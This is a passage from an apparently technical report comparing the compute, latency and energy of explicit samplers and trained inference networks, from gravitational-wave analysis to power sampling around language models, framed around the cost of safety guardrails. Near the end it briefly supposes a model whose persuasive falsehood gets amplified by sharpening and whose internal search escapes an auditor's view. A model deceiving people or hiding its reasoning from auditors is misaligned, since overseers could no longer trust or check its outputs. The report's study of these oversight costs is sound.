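A network that is updated often must answer many queries between updates to save compute overall. Training an inference network with a billion weights on 10 billion simulated cases, at about six operations per weight per case, takes 6 × 10^19 operations. The four-chain sampler in the earlier example used 16 trillion operations per query, so a network that gives unchecked answers makes up for its training compute after about 3.75 million queries. If a program weights 2,200 draws for every answer, the saving per query falls to 7.2 trillion operations and the break-even point rises to about 8.3 million queries.

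With weekly retraining, the system would need that many queries every week. A popular assistant might receive enough, but a guardrail for a specialized laboratory might not. Continuing from the old weights could reduce the requirement considerably. If 1% of the original training were enough after each update, the compute saved by unchecked answers would offset that training after 37,500 queries. Fewer queries would also be needed if the sampler called a large language model at every step, because it would use more compute per query.

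Developers can prepare for some changes in advance by training a network that takes the width of the prior, or the choice of model, as an additional input, as Kühmichel and colleagues describe. One training run then covers many variants, but only those the developers included. Developers can also train a network to compute the likelihood, which stays valid when only the prior changes. Getting a posterior then takes a new MCMC run for every data set, which removes most of the network's speed advantage.

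Importance weighting can also keep an old network usable after a small change. Suppose new evidence about greenhouse sensors halves the likelihood of the log given a faulty sensor, from 0.4 to 0.2. The correct posterior becomes 43% for the vent, 43% for the sensor and 14% for the heater. If the network still returns the old posterior of 30%, 60% and 10%, its draws need weights in the ratio 2 to 1 to 2. The effective sample size is then 89% of the number of draws, so retraining can wait. Weighting can't help if the update adds a fourth explanation, because the old network never samples it.

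As the model drifts away from the one used in training, more queries will fail the checks and reach the sampler. Suppose the escalated share rises by g with each query after training. Over Q queries, the average extra sampler time is gSQ/2 per query, while training adds T/Q. The sum is lowest when the two are equal, which gives

Q = √(2T/(gS)).

In the decision model, training takes 5,100 seconds and the sampler takes 47 seconds per query. If the share of queries sent to the sampler rises by one percentage point every 1,000 queries, retraining about every 4,700 queries minimizes total compute time. Training and the extra sampling then each add about 1.1 seconds per query. If training took 100 times as long, the best interval and both of these per-query times would be ten times as long.

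## What do latency and energy look like on real hardware?

A trained network takes about a second to produce a posterior for gravitational waves from merging neutron stars, while a recent explicit sampler takes one to two minutes on a similar GPU. In 2024, a standard sampler took up to 11 hours on 480 processor cores. Compressing the data saved time and energy, but parallel hardware mostly saved time.

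### Many short chains or one long one

Suppose each chain needs 200 warm-up steps and the user wants 2,048 draws. A single long chain takes 200 + 2,048 = 2,248 steps, one after another. With 2,048 chains running in parallel, each one goes through its own warm-up and keeps only the next step. The user then waits for 201 steps, while the hardware computes 2,048 × 201 = 411,648. Intermediate numbers of chains give:

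| Chains | Steps in sequence | Total steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,248 | 2,248 |
| 4 | 712 | 2,848 |
| 64 | 232 | 14,848 |
| 2,048 | 201 | 411,648 |

Going from 64 chains to 2,048 shortens the wait by 13% but takes 28 times as much arithmetic. Adding more chains can't bring the wait below 200 steps, because every chain has to complete the warm-up.

The table overstates the long chain's efficiency because its draws are correlated. If it needs ten steps per effective draw, it takes 20,680 steps to match 2,048 independent draws. The short chains then use about 20 times as much arithmetic, instead of 183 times, and finish about 100 times sooner. This assumes that 200 steps are enough to remove the influence of the starting points. Averaging over 2,048 chains divides the random error by about 45 but doesn't reduce any bias that remains from those points. Warm-up is often the larger part of the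 computation. *GPU-Accelerated Hierarchical Bayesian Inference with Application to Modeling Cosmic Populations* (2021) notes that tuning the sampler can take most of the running time when only a modest number of draws is needed.

Extra chains add no waiting time until the GPU is full. If it can run 64 evaluations at once and each batch takes a millisecond, 64 chains finish in 232 milliseconds. With 2,048 chains, each step needs 32 batches, so the run takes 6.4 seconds, compared with 2.2 seconds for a single chain. The GPU may have room for thousands of chains if the likelihood is a one-line formula, but a few chains could fill it if the likelihood runs a large neural network. The same limits apply to SMC particles.

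### Solving for a whole chain at once

Warm-up would take less time if the hardware could work on step 150 before finishing step 149. Zoltowski, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Parallelizing MCMC Across the Sequence Length*, make this possible by drawing all the random numbers in advance. Each step then becomes a fixed function of the previous state,

sₜ = fₜ(sₜ₋₁),

and the whole chain is the solution to a system of equations. The program guesses every state at once, then corrects all the guesses together with Newton's method, which replaces each function with a straight-line approximation near the current guess.

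Straight-line steps are easy to combine into one. If one step turns s into 0.5s + 1 and the next turns s into 0.8s + 2, the two together turn s into 0.4s + 2.8. Parallel hardware can merge all neighbouring pairs at the same time, then pairs of pairs, so merging 1,024 steps takes about ten rounds. The program then makes new approximations around the corrected states and repeats until the states stop changing.

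The result matches, within a small numerical tolerance, the chain that an ordinary run with the same random numbers would produce, so an auditor can still recheck any step. The accept-or-reject decision is discontinuous and has no useful derivative. The program therefore uses a smooth substitute for the derivative but applies the exact rule when taking the step.

On a curved two-dimensional target, 147 cycles reproduced 100,000 steps of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Each cycle evaluates every step, so the program made about 14.7 million step evaluations instead of 100,000. With 768 unknowns, each step also has a 768 × 768 matrix of derivatives, and storing these matrices for a chain of 4,096 steps would take about 9.7 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Zoltowski and colleagues therefore mostly use an approximation that keeps only the diagonal of each matrix, which takes about 13 megabytes here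 but may need more cycles.

They measured these speed-ups over ordinary sampling, leaving out the one-off time to compile the program:

| Problem | Sampler | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| School test scores, 18 unknowns | Gibbs | about 2 |
| Credit risk, small numbers of chains | MALA | up to 20 or 30 |
| Credit risk, 32 chains | MALA | slightly slower than ordinary sampling |
| Sentiment of film reviews, 768 unknowns, 4 chains | MALA | over 3 |

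Gibbs sampling redraws one unknown at a time from its probability given all the others. The speed-up disappeared with 32 chains because the work filled the GPU. Longer parallel runs and additional chains use the same hardware, and based on the timings, running several small batches one after another would probably have been faster than running all 32 chains together.

Stopping before full convergence can save more time. With two chains, eight cycles took little more than a tenth of the time and gave samples of nearly the same quality. However, each state then no longer follows exactly from the previous one, so an auditor who rechecked the steps would find mismatches.

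Most of the test targets had a single peak. Zoltowski and colleagues also handled a mixture of Gaussians, but they warn that the corrections may become unstable on targets with many peaks. Their experiments used fixed step sizes, whereas practitioners usually tune the step size during warm-up. Zoltowski and colleagues also expect the method to do poorly when each target evaluation needs a lot of memory, which would probably include likelihoods computed by large networks.

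### A network and samplers on the same signal

Two neutron stars that spiral together emit gravitational waves, which the LIGO and Virgo detectors can record for minutes before the stars collide. The posterior covers up to 17 unknowns, including the stars' masses, their distance and their position in the sky. Astronomers need the position quickly because the collision also produces light that fades. For the first such detection, GW170817, they found the light 11 hours after the signal.

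To evaluate the likelihood for one set of parameter values, a program computes the wave those values would produce and compares it with the recording at about 260,000 frequencies per detector. A common shortcut is to compare each wave with a reference wave that already fits well. The ratio between the two changes slowly with frequency, so a few thousand frequency bins are enough.

Wouters, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Robust parameter estimation within minutes on gravitational wave signals*, timed a standard sampler, pBilby, on GW170817. It took 9.6 or 11 hours on 480 processor cores, depending on the model of the wave. Their extended version of Jim, a GPU program that uses the shortcut, took 27 or 34 minutes on one GPU. Jim runs 1,000 chains of MALA and trains a small network on their states to propose long jumps. It keeps the acceptance test, so it is an explicit sampler with learned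 proposals. Training the network takes about 15 minutes per signal, and drawing the final samples takes about one minute.

Jim's posteriors closely matched pBilby's. The largest difference for any single parameter was 0.018, on a scale from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for completely different ones. On 200 simulated signals, Jim's credible intervals also contained the true values about as often as they should.

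*Ab Initio Real-Time Gravitational-Wave Parameter Estimation* (Yallup, Prathaban and colleagues, July 2026) reported much shorter times without any learned parts. It uses nested sampling, which resembles the splitting method from the frost example with likelihood in place of temperature. The program draws 512 points from the prior, removes the 64 with the lowest likelihood and uses short MCMC runs to replace them with new points of higher likelihood. It repeats the removal and replacement until little of the posterior is left to find.

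With the full data, the median time over 100 simulated signals was 12 minutes on one GPU and 5 minutes on four. With the compression shortcut, it was 89 seconds on one GPU. Each run gave about 4,000 effective draws, and the posteriors passed a calibration test, except that the shortcut gave unreliable ranges for the exact time of the collision. Summing over that time on a grid solved the problem but raised the median to 132 seconds.

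This speed depends on knowing the problem well. Computing the wave takes most of the time, but changing only the sky position leaves the wave's shape unchanged, so the program updates the unknowns in small groups and reuses the stored shape when it can. When Yallup and colleagues removed the grouping and gave the sampler a similar amount of work, its ranges for every unknown contained the true value far too rarely. A sampler over theories would also need groupings suited to each kind of theory.

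The leading amortized method for these signals is DINGO-BNS, which Dax, Green and colleagues described in *Real-time gravitational-wave inference for binary neutron stars using machine learning* (2024; published in *Nature* in 2025). They trained the network for current detectors on 30 million simulated signals, each used 200 times, for a total of 6 billion training cases. Yallup and colleagues put the training at days of GPU time. The trained network generates 50,000 draws in 0.37 seconds, and computing importance weights for them takes another 0.19 seconds.

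For GW170817, the weighted draws had an effective sample size of about 5,400, or 10.8% of the number drawn. For GW190425, a second neutron-star merger, the figure was 51%. Dax and colleagues also found that networks were less efficient when trained to handle more varied noise. A network trained for the changing noise of a whole observing run averaged 25% on one set of simulated signals, compared with 57% for networks trained on a single noise level.

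The times for GW170817 compare as follows:

| Method | Hardware | Time | Not included |
|---|---|---|---|
| pBilby, full data | 480 processor cores | 9.6 to 11 hours | – |
| Jim, compressed data | 1 GPU (A100) | 27 to 34 minutes | – |
| Nested sampling, full data | 1 GPU (GH200) | 18 minutes | 3 minutes of compilation |
| Nested sampling, full data | 4 GPUs (GH200) | 7.5 minutes | 3 minutes of compilation |
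| Nested sampling, compressed data | 1 GPU (GH200) | 125 seconds | 3 minutes of compilation, finding the reference wave |
| DINGO-BNS, compressed data | 1 GPU (H100) | 0.56 seconds | training, 18 seconds of compilation |

The GH200 contains an H100, so the last two rows use similar hardware. On compressed data, the sampler takes about 220 times as long as the network for a similar number of effective draws. When DINGO-BNS weights its draws with the exact likelihood on the full data, it takes 13 seconds, compared with 1,090 seconds for the sampler, so the ratio falls to about 84. The sampler also used a frequency range about twice as wide. Yallup and colleagues estimate that matching the ranges would roughly halve the sampler's work per evaluation, which would bring the ratio to about 40.

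An explicit method can be faster still if its designer knows roughly what the posterior looks like. *Robust, Rapid, and Simple Gravitational-wave Parameter Estimation* (Nitz, 2024) uses importance sampling guided by an approximate measure of how quickly the likelihood changes with the unknowns. The draws can all run in parallel, and Nitz reports results in seconds with modest resources. The median efficiency was 35% for neutron-star pairs in a simpler model with aligned spins. For black-hole pairs with 15 unknowns, it was 20% with two detectors and 9% with three.

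The DINGO-BNS network can estimate the sky position up to a minute before the collision, using the signal received so far, and update the estimate as more data come in. A sampler that takes 90 seconds probably can't do this. However, the network may need retraining when the wave model, prior or set of detectors changes. Yallup and colleagues suggest combining the two methods by starting the sampler from the network's proposals.

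### Energy as power multiplied by time

The simplest energy estimate multiplies the power of the hardware by the running time. The slower of the two pBilby runs on GW170817 used ten processors with a rated power of 240 watts each for 10.99 hours:

10 × 0.24 kW × 10.99 h = 26.4 kWh.

Jim used one 400-watt GPU for 33.7 minutes with the same wave model, or 0.22 kWh, about 120 times less.

Most of that saving probably comes from compressing the data. Wouters and colleagues also ran an ordinary version of Bilby with the same kind of compression on one 120-watt processor, which took 4.68 hours and used 0.56 kWh. Jim was about eight times as fast as that run but reduced energy use only by a factor of about 2.5, because the GPU's rated power is more than three times the processor's.

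Their totals for 204 analyses follow the same pattern, with 3,599 kWh for pBilby, 91 kWh for Bilby with this compression and 34 kWh for Jim. Another form of compression brought Bilby down to 32 kWh, but it requires first computing a set of basic wave shapes, which uses an estimated 27 kWh. So explicit methods can also need upfront computation that, like training, is worthwhile only over many queries.

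Yallup and colleagues and Dax and colleagues report running times without energy figures. If each of their GPUs draws 700 watts, an assumption that ignores the rest of the computer, the same arithmetic gives:

| Run on GW170817 | Assumed power | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Nested sampling, full data, 1 GPU | 700 W | 212 Wh |
| Nested sampling, full data, 4 GPUs | 2,800 W | 350 Wh |
| Nested sampling, compressed data | 700 W | 24 Wh |
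| DINGO-BNS | 700 W | 0.11 Wh |

Moving from one GPU to four cuts the wait by 59% and raises energy use by 65%. The GPUs must exchange information every time the program replaces points, and Yallup and colleagues note that such synchronization quickly becomes the bottleneck because each GPU is so fast.

The network uses little energy per query, but it saves energy overall only if it answers enough queries to offset its training. If training took five GPU-days, it used 84 kWh, as much as about 3,500 runs of the compressed sampler. When Wouters and colleagues wrote in April 2024, astronomers had observed two neutron-star mergers, so the network may never save energy on real signals alone. Its developers can still justify the training because the network saves minutes on each event.

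All of these energy figures are estimates rather than power-meter readings. Wouters and colleagues multiplied average running times by the manufacturers' rated power, and they extrapolated their pBilby total from four runs to 204. Rated power leaves out cooling and much of the surrounding machine, but a chip that is waiting for data may draw less than its rating. *On the utility of graphics cards to perform massively parallel simulation* (2009), which ran SMC and population-based MCMC on a GPU, gave an even rougher estimate that a GPU would use around a tenth of the energy of an equivalent processor cluster in many situations. These uncertainties could erase Jim's 2.5-fold advantage, though probably not a hundredfold difference. The few available estimates therefore give only a rough idea of how much extra energy a sampler uses, and metered runs at equal accuracy would be much more informative.

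### Chips built for sampling

Some hardware generates random samples physically instead of simulating them with ordinary arithmetic. Its basic unit is often a probabilistic bit, or p-bit, which switches randomly between −1 and +1. Its input I sets how often it takes each value:

probability of +1 = (1 + tanh I)/2.

A p-bit is equally likely to take either value when its input is 0, and it is at +1 about 88% of the time when its input is 1. If each p-bit represents one yes-or-no statement and the connections between p-bits set their inputs, the circuit performs Gibbs sampling. According to *A Unified Performance-Cost Landscape of Parallel p-bit Ising Machines* (2026), small magnetic devices can supply the randomness within nanoseconds, and researchers have used p-bit networks for Bayesian inference and parallel tempering.

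This kind of hardware could run the search outside a trained network and make each step much faster. But the standard circuits can only represent target distributions defined by a bias on each variable and connections between pairs of variables. A likelihood from a large neural network does not fit that form directly, so ordinary hardware would still have to compute it, or a simpler target would have to approximate it.

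*From Independent to Correlated Diffusion* (2026) compares how efficiently GPUs, reprogrammable chips and magnetic devices generate 32-bit random numbers, but its figures for the magnetic devices are projections, and the comparison doesn't cover a complete inference. If random numbers account for 5% of a sampler's energy, a chip that used no energy to generate them would save only 5%. The gravitational-wave samplers do most of their work computing waves. The gain could be much larger for targets that the chip can represent completely, because Gibbs sampling then makes up nearly all the work.

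Chips for continuous unknowns are newer. *First hardware demonstration of a continuous-state probabilistic computer with programmable energy-defined sampling* (October 2026) describes one and claims it is the first of its kind. Comparing any such chip with a GPU requires the time and energy for a whole posterior at a stated accuracy, including the energy for loading the problem and reading out the samples.

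Faster steps would let a chain cross between some separated peaks in a practical amount of time. At a billion steps per second, the chain that needs about 66 million steps to cross between Gaussians at −6 and +6 would take 0.07 seconds. But if the peaks were at −8 and +8, the crossing would take about 8 × 10^13 steps, or 22 hours on the same chip, so parallel tempering would still be necessary.

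## What does an explicit sampler cost when it is run around a language model?

In the main experiments so far, explicit samplers run around language models generate about 9 to 64 times as many tokens as ordinary decoding. If the candidates run in parallel on otherwise idle hardware, the user may wait only one and a half to three times as long. The extra computation has improved accuracy on moderately hard mathematics problems but not on harder ones, and there is evidence that these samplers do not reach their target distribution.

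### Sharpening whole answers

A language model writes one token at a time, drawing each from a distribution that depends on the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the drawn tokens gives the probability p(x) of a complete answer x. A sampler can therefore use the model for both its proposals and its target.

The most studied target of this kind is the power distribution,

π(x) = p(x)^α / Z,

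where α is greater than 1 and Z is the sum of p(x)^α over every possible answer. Raising probabilities to a power favours answers that were already likely, which is called sharpening. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.3 and gives seven different wrong answers 0.1 each. It will answer wrongly 70% of the time, although the correct answer is the most likely one. With α = 4, the correct answer's value becomes 0.0081 and each wrong answer's becomes 0.0001, so the correct answer's share rises to 92%.

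Lowering the temperature is a simpler way to sharpen. It raises each next-token probability to a power α and renormalizes before drawing the token, so a temperature of 0.25 corresponds to α = 4. This adds almost no computation, but it gives a different distribution because it sharpens each choice without accounting for what can follow. Suppose a solution can start with step A, with probability 0.4, or step B, with probability 0.6. A has only one continuation, while B has two equally likely ones, so the three complete solutions have probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3.

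| First step | Original model | Temperature 0.25 | Power distribution, α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 16.5% | 61% |
| B | 60% | 83.5% | 39% |

Low-temperature sampling weights A and B by 0.4⁴ and 0.6⁴, so it favours B. The power distribution weights them by 0.4⁴ and 0.3⁴ + 0.3⁴, so it favours A, which leads to the most likely complete solution. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) argue that this helps with reasoning, where a likely early step may lead only to unlikely continuations.

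### Rewriting one answer repeatedly

Karan and Du sample from the power distribution with Metropolis–Hastings, a version of the Metropolis rule that also corrects for proposals that favour some texts over others. Their program works as follows:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens at temperature 0.25.
2. The program picks a random position anywhere in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there to the end of the block.
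3. The program accepts or rejects the new version, using the probabilities of both versions under the target and under the proposal.
4. After ten such attempts, the model writes the next block.

In the two-step example, a proposal to replace B with A has an acceptance ratio of 8, so the program always accepts it. The program accepts the reverse proposal with probability one eighth. Given enough attempts, this correction raises A's share from 16.5% to the correct 61%.

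The number of tokens depends on how much text each attempt rewrites. After k blocks of B tokens, the text is kB tokens long, and rewriting from a random position regenerates half of it on average. With N attempts per block and a final length of T, the total is about

N × (B/2) × (1 + 2 + … + T/B) ≈ N·T²/(4B).

Dividing by T gives the number of tokens generated per token of the final answer. Karan and Du's answers to mathematics problems averaged 679 tokens, so the multiplier is

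10 × 679 / (4 × 192) = 8.84.

This estimate is somewhat too low, because it leaves out the first draft of each block and rounds the sum down. *Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller formula, 1 + N(T/B + 1)/4, which comes to about 12.3. Both results increase with the length of the answer, and the fuller formula gives 43.5 for 3,072 tokens, the longest answer Karan and Du allowed.

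Karan and Du compared their sampler with the same models after reinforcement learning. They used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a standard method that rewards a model for answers a program can check, and trained on problems from the MATH collection. The tests below are MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks. The figures are percentages of correct answers with one answer per problem:

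| Model and test | Original model | Temperature 0.25 | Power sampling | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

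On MATH500, the sampler came within four points of GRPO for both Qwen models, but low temperature alone gave most of the improvement. The programming results are less convincing. GRPO training made Phi-3.5-mini worse at programming, so comparing the sampler with GRPO on that model is not a strong test. Azizi and colleagues also measured 64.0% on HumanEval for the original Qwen2.5-7B, nearly twice Karan and Du's figure, which suggests that much of the apparent gain depends on how the test is run.

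### Writing 64 answers at once

Metropolis–Hastings is slow because each attempt must finish before the next begins. Azizi and colleagues' Power-SMC instead applies sequential Monte Carlo to many answers in parallel. In their main experiments, it keeps 64 candidate answers and extends each one token at a time, sampling at low temperature.

After each token, the program multiplies the candidate's weight by p(token)^α / q(token), where q is the low-temperature probability of drawing that token. Whichever token is drawn, this ratio equals the sum of p(u)^α over all next tokens u, which is close to 1 when one token has most of the probability and small when the probability is spread over many tokens. Azizi and colleagues prove that, among proposals that depend only on the text so far, sampling at this temperature is the only one for which the choice of token adds no randomness to the weights.

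In the two-step example, about 11 of the 64 candidates start with A and 53 with B. At the second step, A has only one continuation, so its candidates keep their weight. B has two equally likely continuations, so its candidates' weights are multiplied by 0.5⁴ + 0.5⁴ = 0.125. The weights then add up to 11 for A and 6.6 for B, which gives A 62% of the total, close to the correct 61%.

Every 64 tokens, the program checks the effective sample size and resamples if it is below half the number of candidates. In the example, the effective sample size is about 26 out of 64, so resampling would leave about 40 candidates that start with A and 24 that start with B. When all the candidates are complete, the program returns one at random, with probability proportional to its weight.

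Applying α = 4 from the first token can concentrate the weight on a few candidates early in generation. Power-SMC therefore raises α gradually from 1 to 4 over the first 100 tokens and adjusts the weights so that the final target stays the same. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the gradual increase raised the effective sample size at the first check from 14.5 to 27.5 and accuracy from 74.0% to 76.2%. Without resampling, accuracy was 72.6%.

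For Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, Azizi and colleagues reported the accuracy and latency below. The last column is calculated from their formulas for answers of equal length, using 679 tokens for Metropolis–Hastings:

| Method | Accuracy | Latency | Tokens generated, relative to standard decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard decoding | 49.8% | 1.00 | 1 |
| Temperature 0.25 | 62.8% | 1.24 | 1 |
| Metropolis–Hastings | 70.6% | 28.3 | 12 with 192-token blocks, 30 with 64-token blocks |
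| Power-SMC, 64 candidates | 71.5% | 1.61 | 64 |

Power-SMC is about 18 times as fast as Metropolis–Hastings but generates two to five times as many tokens. With N candidates and T tokens per answer, the model computes N × T next-token distributions. At two operations per weight per token, a 679-token answer from a model with seven billion weights takes about 9.5 trillion operations, and 64 candidates of that length take about 610 trillion.

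Latency grows so little because a GPU generating a single answer leaves most of its computing capacity unused. It spends much of each step reading the model's weights from memory, and all 64 candidates can share one reading. If the answers are equally long, a latency 1.61 times that of one candidate means that the GPU produces tokens about 40 times as fast. Sharing the weights should also keep energy use from rising 64-fold, although Azizi and colleagues did not measure energy.

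A busy server may not have this spare capacity, because it can already fill the GPU with answers for different users. Giving each user 64 candidates would then mean serving far fewer users or buying more hardware. Azizi and colleagues measured latency with the Hugging Face library, without a specialized serving engine, so their figures are for one user with a GPU to themselves. Across their four models and four tests, latency ranged from 0.76 to 3.14 times that of standard decoding. Memory was less of a problem because candidates copied from the same ancestor can share stored results. Peak use on MATH500 rose only from 15.5 to 18.4 gigabytes.

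### Do these samplers reach their target?

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) argue in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that neither method samples accurately from the power distribution with a realistic amount of compute. In their run of Power-SMC with 64 candidates, the effective sample size fell to about 8 within 64 tokens of each resampling. By the end, the candidates had only six distinct beginnings among them. Azizi and colleagues' gradual sharpening reduces the early collapse, but resampling still left only about 14 distinct ancestors on average.

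A correct sampler should also give different results for different values of α. Talwar and colleagues tried 1.5, 2 and 4 on one problem, and Power-SMC's answers fell within nearly the same narrow range of probabilities each time. As α rose, a Metropolis–Hastings chain of 400 attempts behaved more like a program that accepts only improvements, and it got stuck on likely answers. They found that a simpler method, which periodically copies the most probable partial answers and drops the rest, reproduces most of Power-SMC's gains without trying to sample from any particular distribution.

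These samplers may therefore work mainly as searches for likely text. That can be good enough for a mathematics problem with one correct answer, but it is a serious flaw in a posterior sampler, which must also return less likely theories in the right proportions, including any that predict harm.

The accuracy gains also shrink or disappear on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, ran Karan and Du's method on problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. They used α = 4, 16 blocks and ten attempts per block, with a limit of 8,192 tokens. In the table, greedy decoding always takes the most likely next token, standard sampling uses a temperature of 0.6, and the last column is for the same model after GRPO:

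| Problems and model | Greedy | Standard | Power sampling | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B-Base | 16.7% | 10.0% | 9.6% | 23.1% |
| AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B-Base | 20.0% | 20.0% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B-Base | 13.3% | 9.6% | 13.8% | 22.9% |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B-Base | 23.3% | 20.8% | 20.4% | 26.3% |

In three of the four rows, power sampling is within half a point of either standard or greedy decoding. In the fourth, it is 3.3 points below both. Each year has only 30 problems, so small differences mean little, but the results show no consistent gain. By the fuller formula, a full-length answer with these settings takes 43.5 times as many tokens as standard decoding.

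Power sampling also left 22.4% of AIME responses without a final answer, compared with 12.2% for standard sampling. The share that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. Sharpening may encourage this because once a model starts repeating itself, each further repetition is very likely and so hardly lowers the probability of the whole text.

On MATH500, Zhang and colleagues found gains of 2.4 to 3.5 points for three models. These are much smaller than the 11 to 25 points that Karan and Du gained over their original models, partly because Zhang and colleagues' baseline, sampled at temperature 0.6, is already sharpened. In Karan and Du's results, power sampling beats sampling at temperature 0.25 by only 3 to 8 points.

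Zhang and colleagues also tested where the advantage of reinforcement learning comes from. They generated most of each answer with Qwen3-4B-Base, but used the trained model's most likely token wherever it differed from the base model's. These substitutions made up about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain on 120 AIME problems. Sharpening the base model's distribution is unlikely to produce the substituted tokens, because the base model gives another token a higher probability at those points.

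### Reducing the number of rewrites

Much of the computation in Metropolis–Hastings goes into rewriting text where the model already had little uncertainty. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, June 2026) uses the entropy of the model's next-token distribution to decide where to rewrite. Entropy is near zero when one token has almost all the probability and higher when several are plausible.

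The program skips any block in which the entropy never exceeds a threshold. In the other blocks, it usually starts rewriting just before a high-entropy point, so that the model can approach the decision differently. It generates five rewrites at once and chooses among them by weight. A local version rewrites only within the current block, so its total number of tokens grows linearly with the length of the answer instead of quadratically.

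With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same serving software, the local version was 3.5 to 8.5 times as fast as Metropolis–Hastings on MATH500 and 9.3 to 12.6 times as fast on HumanEval. It reached 75.4% accuracy on MATH500, compared with the 74.8% that Karan and Du reported. The 75.4% is the best result from several thresholds, but in runs with eight random seeds, the gains on MATH500 were statistically significant at the lower thresholds. Because each attempt produces five rewrites in parallel, the saving in total tokens is probably smaller than the saving in time.

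The local version is faster, but its acceptance rule is less exact. The chance of choosing a particular starting point depends on the text, and the program omits the factor that would correct for this. Guo and colleagues found that the local version's answers had nearly the same distribution of probabilities as those from Metropolis–Hastings, but this is only weak evidence of accuracy if Metropolis–Hastings has not converged either.

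Other methods try to estimate what can follow each choice. In the two-step example, a program given the information that B's continuations would cut B's weight to an eighth could choose A 61% of the time from the start. Researchers call this information about the future a twist. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) estimates the twist from several short continuations written by the model. This takes 2.5 to 3.5 times as long as standard decoding but is up to ten times as fast as Metropolis–Hastings. According to Talwar and colleagues, the weakness is that long continuations vary so much in probability that one usually dominates the estimate.

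A separate network can also learn the twist. Karan and Du describe twisted SMC, a 2024 method by Zhao and colleagues that trains a network to predict how well each partial text will eventually score and uses the predictions to guide the candidates. The target can then combine the model's own probability with an outside score, such as a reward. In 2025, Loula and colleagues applied SMC to text that must meet constraints, such as the grammar of a programming language. Such steering is closer to posterior inference than sharpening is, because the language model acts as a prior and the score or constraint as a likelihood.

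*Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) runs parallel tempering around a language model to avoid getting stuck on one answer, but every added chain takes more computation.

### Training the model to do the sampler's job

The amortized alternative is to fine-tune the language model so that ordinary decoding samples from the target. Talwar and colleagues point out that a common form of reinforcement learning already does something similar. It maximizes the average reward r(x) minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model, and the best possible result is

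p(x)·exp(r(x)/β) / Z.

If x is a theory, p(x) is its prior probability, r(x) is the log-likelihood of the data and β = 1, this distribution is exactly the posterior. But training minimizes the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which can make a network stop sampling from peaks it already covers. In 2023, Hu and colleagues instead used the GFlowNet objective to fine-tune language models to sample from posteriors, for example over the reasoning that connects a question to its answer.

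*Sharpen Without Search* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on the output of Power-SMC. The model generates 16 candidates for each training problem, and a frozen copy of the original model scores them. The method resamples the candidates as usual, then trains the model to make the higher-weighted ones more likely, without needing correct answers.

After training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B used one generation per MATH500 problem and recovered 94% of the gain that the untrained model got from 16 candidates. It scored 2.4 points higher than the published result for Power-SMC with 64 candidates, but the difference is within the standard error of about 2.9 points.

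Training ran for 300 steps, with two problems per step and 16 candidates per problem, so it generated 9,600 candidates. Writing a token takes about two operations per weight, scoring it with the frozen copy takes another two, and updating the model takes about six. Training therefore used roughly as much arithmetic as writing 48,000 ordinary answers. Each later query generates one answer instead of the sampler's 16, so the compute saved equals the compute used for training after about 3,200 queries of similar length. This assumes a single successful training run.

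The trained model reproduces the accuracy gain better than it reproduces the target distribution. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues estimated that it had sharpened its next-token probabilities by an exponent of 1.19 to 2.02, depending on the training settings, while the target was α = 4. This is partly because the objective includes an extra term that keeps the model close to low-temperature sampling and prevents it from putting all its probability on one answer.

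Talwar and colleagues also fine-tuned models toward the power distribution, using a different objective, and their models came much closer to it than Power-SMC did. But the accuracy gains over low-temperature sampling were inconsistent and limited to certain models and tasks. This is further evidence that the improvement in answers does not come from sampling the power distribution accurately.

### What carries over to a posterior over theories

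The relationship between candidates, computation and delay should carry over fairly directly to a program that generates theories with a language model and weights them by how well they fit the data. Generating N theories of T tokens would also take N × T next-token computations. The program could generate the theories in parallel, but evaluating the likelihoods would take further computation. The accuracy results carry over much less well, because these experiments used small models and rewarded a single correct answer.

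Sharpening would be harmful in a guardrail. With α = 4, the greenhouse posterior changes from 30% to 5.9% for the open vent, from 60% to 94.0% for the faulty sensor, and from 10% to 0.07% for the failing heater. This nearly eliminates the failing heater, the explanation under which another temperature drop is most likely. A posterior sampler should use an exponent of 1. That would make the target less extreme, but strong evidence can still concentrate the weights on a few candidates.

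An outer sampler makes part of the process visible. An auditor could read the 64 partial answers at each resampling step, check their weights and see which ones the program dropped. But the model would still compute every next-token probability with its learned parameters, and a sharpening sampler selects by those same probabilities. If the answer with probability 0.3 in the first example were a persuasive falsehood, sharpening would raise its share to 92%, just as it did for the correct answer. If the model had learned to search internally, the program would run that search at every token of every candidate.

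## How large an overhead could a safety-motivated system afford?

In a competitive market, even a 10% overhead may be too much, while some research users could accept a factor of 10 or 100. If AI prices keep falling 5- to 10-fold a year, a system that costs ten times as much as its rivals reaches any given price 12 to 17 months after they do. Users of a research tool can often wait that long. A guardrail has to keep up with the agent it supervises, so its operator would have to pay the extra cost immediately.

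### Three kinds of alignment tax

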